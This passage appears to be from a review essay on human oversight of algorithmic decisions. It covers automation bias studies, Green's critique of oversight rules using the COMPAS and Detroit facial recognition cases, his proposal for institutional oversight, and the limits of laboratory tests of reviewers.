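The evidence for telling reviewers how confident the system is is weaker. In the 2024 analysis, neither this nor explanations made a significant difference. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis, but the Theta figures show that overall performance can rise while detection falls.

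In the Theta experiment, people spent longer on wrong answers when they had sources (about 83 seconds, compared with 53 without) and caught more of them. The sources may have caused both changes, so we can't tell what extra time alone would do. Reviewers with nothing to check an answer against may still accept it, even if they spend longer on it.

Planted errors measure detection, but these experiments do not establish that they also make reviewers more careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and asking them to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the system. Both are sensible recommendations, but they are not test results.

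Training helps only up to a point. Green reports that automation bias persists after training, and even after explicit instructions to verify the output. Subject expertise seems to protect people more, though not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, both the most and the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were right 45.5 percent of the time and the least experienced 19.8 percent.

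### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He argues that little evidence supports any of these approaches. People often follow wrong outputs and override right ones, and the explanations that policymakers recommend don't reliably help.

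His more original argument is that when a government relies on oversight that doesn't work, requiring a human reviewer reassures people that a flawed system is safe to use. An agency can then praise the software as better than people while citing human judgement as the protection against its errors.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. It recognised concerns about the tool's accuracy and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has a purpose only if it can change sentences, so it needs to be good enough to do so.

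Oversight rules also move the blame to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the police investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective should have checked more carefully, but the leadership chose to use such a system.

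Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be banned outright. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can make most of the decisions.
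- If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should decide.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency would also have to show that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. It would test the arrangement on members of the public and then on practitioners, and keep monitoring it after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council approves it.

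If a city wanted to use the Joint Research Centre's generic model to hire staff, most of the rules that Green surveyed would allow it as long as a recruiter made the final choice. Green's proposal would require the city to test first whether recruiters resist the model's preference for men. The experiment suggests they don't, so the city would have to change the model or not use it.

This seems a clear improvement for serious decisions. Most of the schemes in earlier sections add human involvement as a decision becomes more serious, whereas Green would often remove the software instead. The drawback is delay, which could harm people if the software is better than the officials it would replace. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* proposes a more modest requirement that whether human control works be assessed continuously and rigorously.

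### Are the reviewers bad, or their jobs?

Reviewers may miss errors because of how organisations design their work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* says that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and what the overseer can do about a problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that researchers have mostly studied attention and technology and neglected oversight as a job. If one sentence on a screen can remove the disadvantage of a clear model, better-designed work might achieve much more. Green himself mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

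He accepts that better design could help somewhat, but doubts that it can solve the problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. The results for hotel reviews support him on this point, but the results for birds don't. Reviewers have the best chance of catching errors when they have information the software lacks, such as what a claimant said on the phone.

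Even good reviewers wouldn't resolve all of his objections. If a surveillance system violates people's rights when it works perfectly, catching its errors won't stop the violation and will make the system easier to defend.

Others reply that accuracy isn't the only purpose of oversight. *Better together* identifies two more: oversight makes a person accountable where an AI system can't be liable, and it allows for empathy and attention to individual circumstances. Someone who wants to explain why her case is unusual may need a human reviewer to listen, even if the reviewer catches few errors.

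Accountability is harder to defend in this way, because the accountable person may be a caseworker with two minutes per file and no say in the choice of software. Green makes this complaint about Detroit. The Joint Research Centre's interviews also suggest that reviewers may put their employer's interests ahead of the applicant's, so oversight meant to ensure fairness probably needs reviewers with some independence from the organisation.

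### From the laboratory to the office

Green wants agencies to begin with laboratory tests, but reviewers may not catch errors at the same rate at work. Errors are usually far more common in experiments. Theta was wrong half the time, and the radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms. An official who sees one error in a hundred files may stop expecting errors and catch a smaller share of them.

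Other differences could make officials better reviewers than the participants in these experiments. Officials may have years of experience, they can ask for another document, and they know that a mistake could make someone lose her home. Most of the people who priced flats or answered Theta's questions had no special knowledge, and their wrong answers harmed nobody. The Joint Research Centre used professionals, who found the task relevant to their work but objected to the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the advice.

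Short experiments also can't reproduce months of routine. The Theta study took most people about 15 minutes, whereas the reviewers of AI-written code in Yu and colleagues' study changed their habits over many sessions. And participants have no manager discouraging overrides, unlike some Polish jobcentre advisers.

Comparisons between designs probably apply to other settings better than the detection rates themselves do. If an alert about unusual cases helps people who price flats, it is worth trying in a benefits office, but the office would have to measure its own detection rate.

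For some decisions, even that may be impossible. A flat has a sale price and a factual question has an answer, but often nobody can establish whether an asylum seeker's account is true. An agency could ask several specialists to decide the same cases independently, but where they disagree, it has no agreed list of errors to measure its reviewers against.
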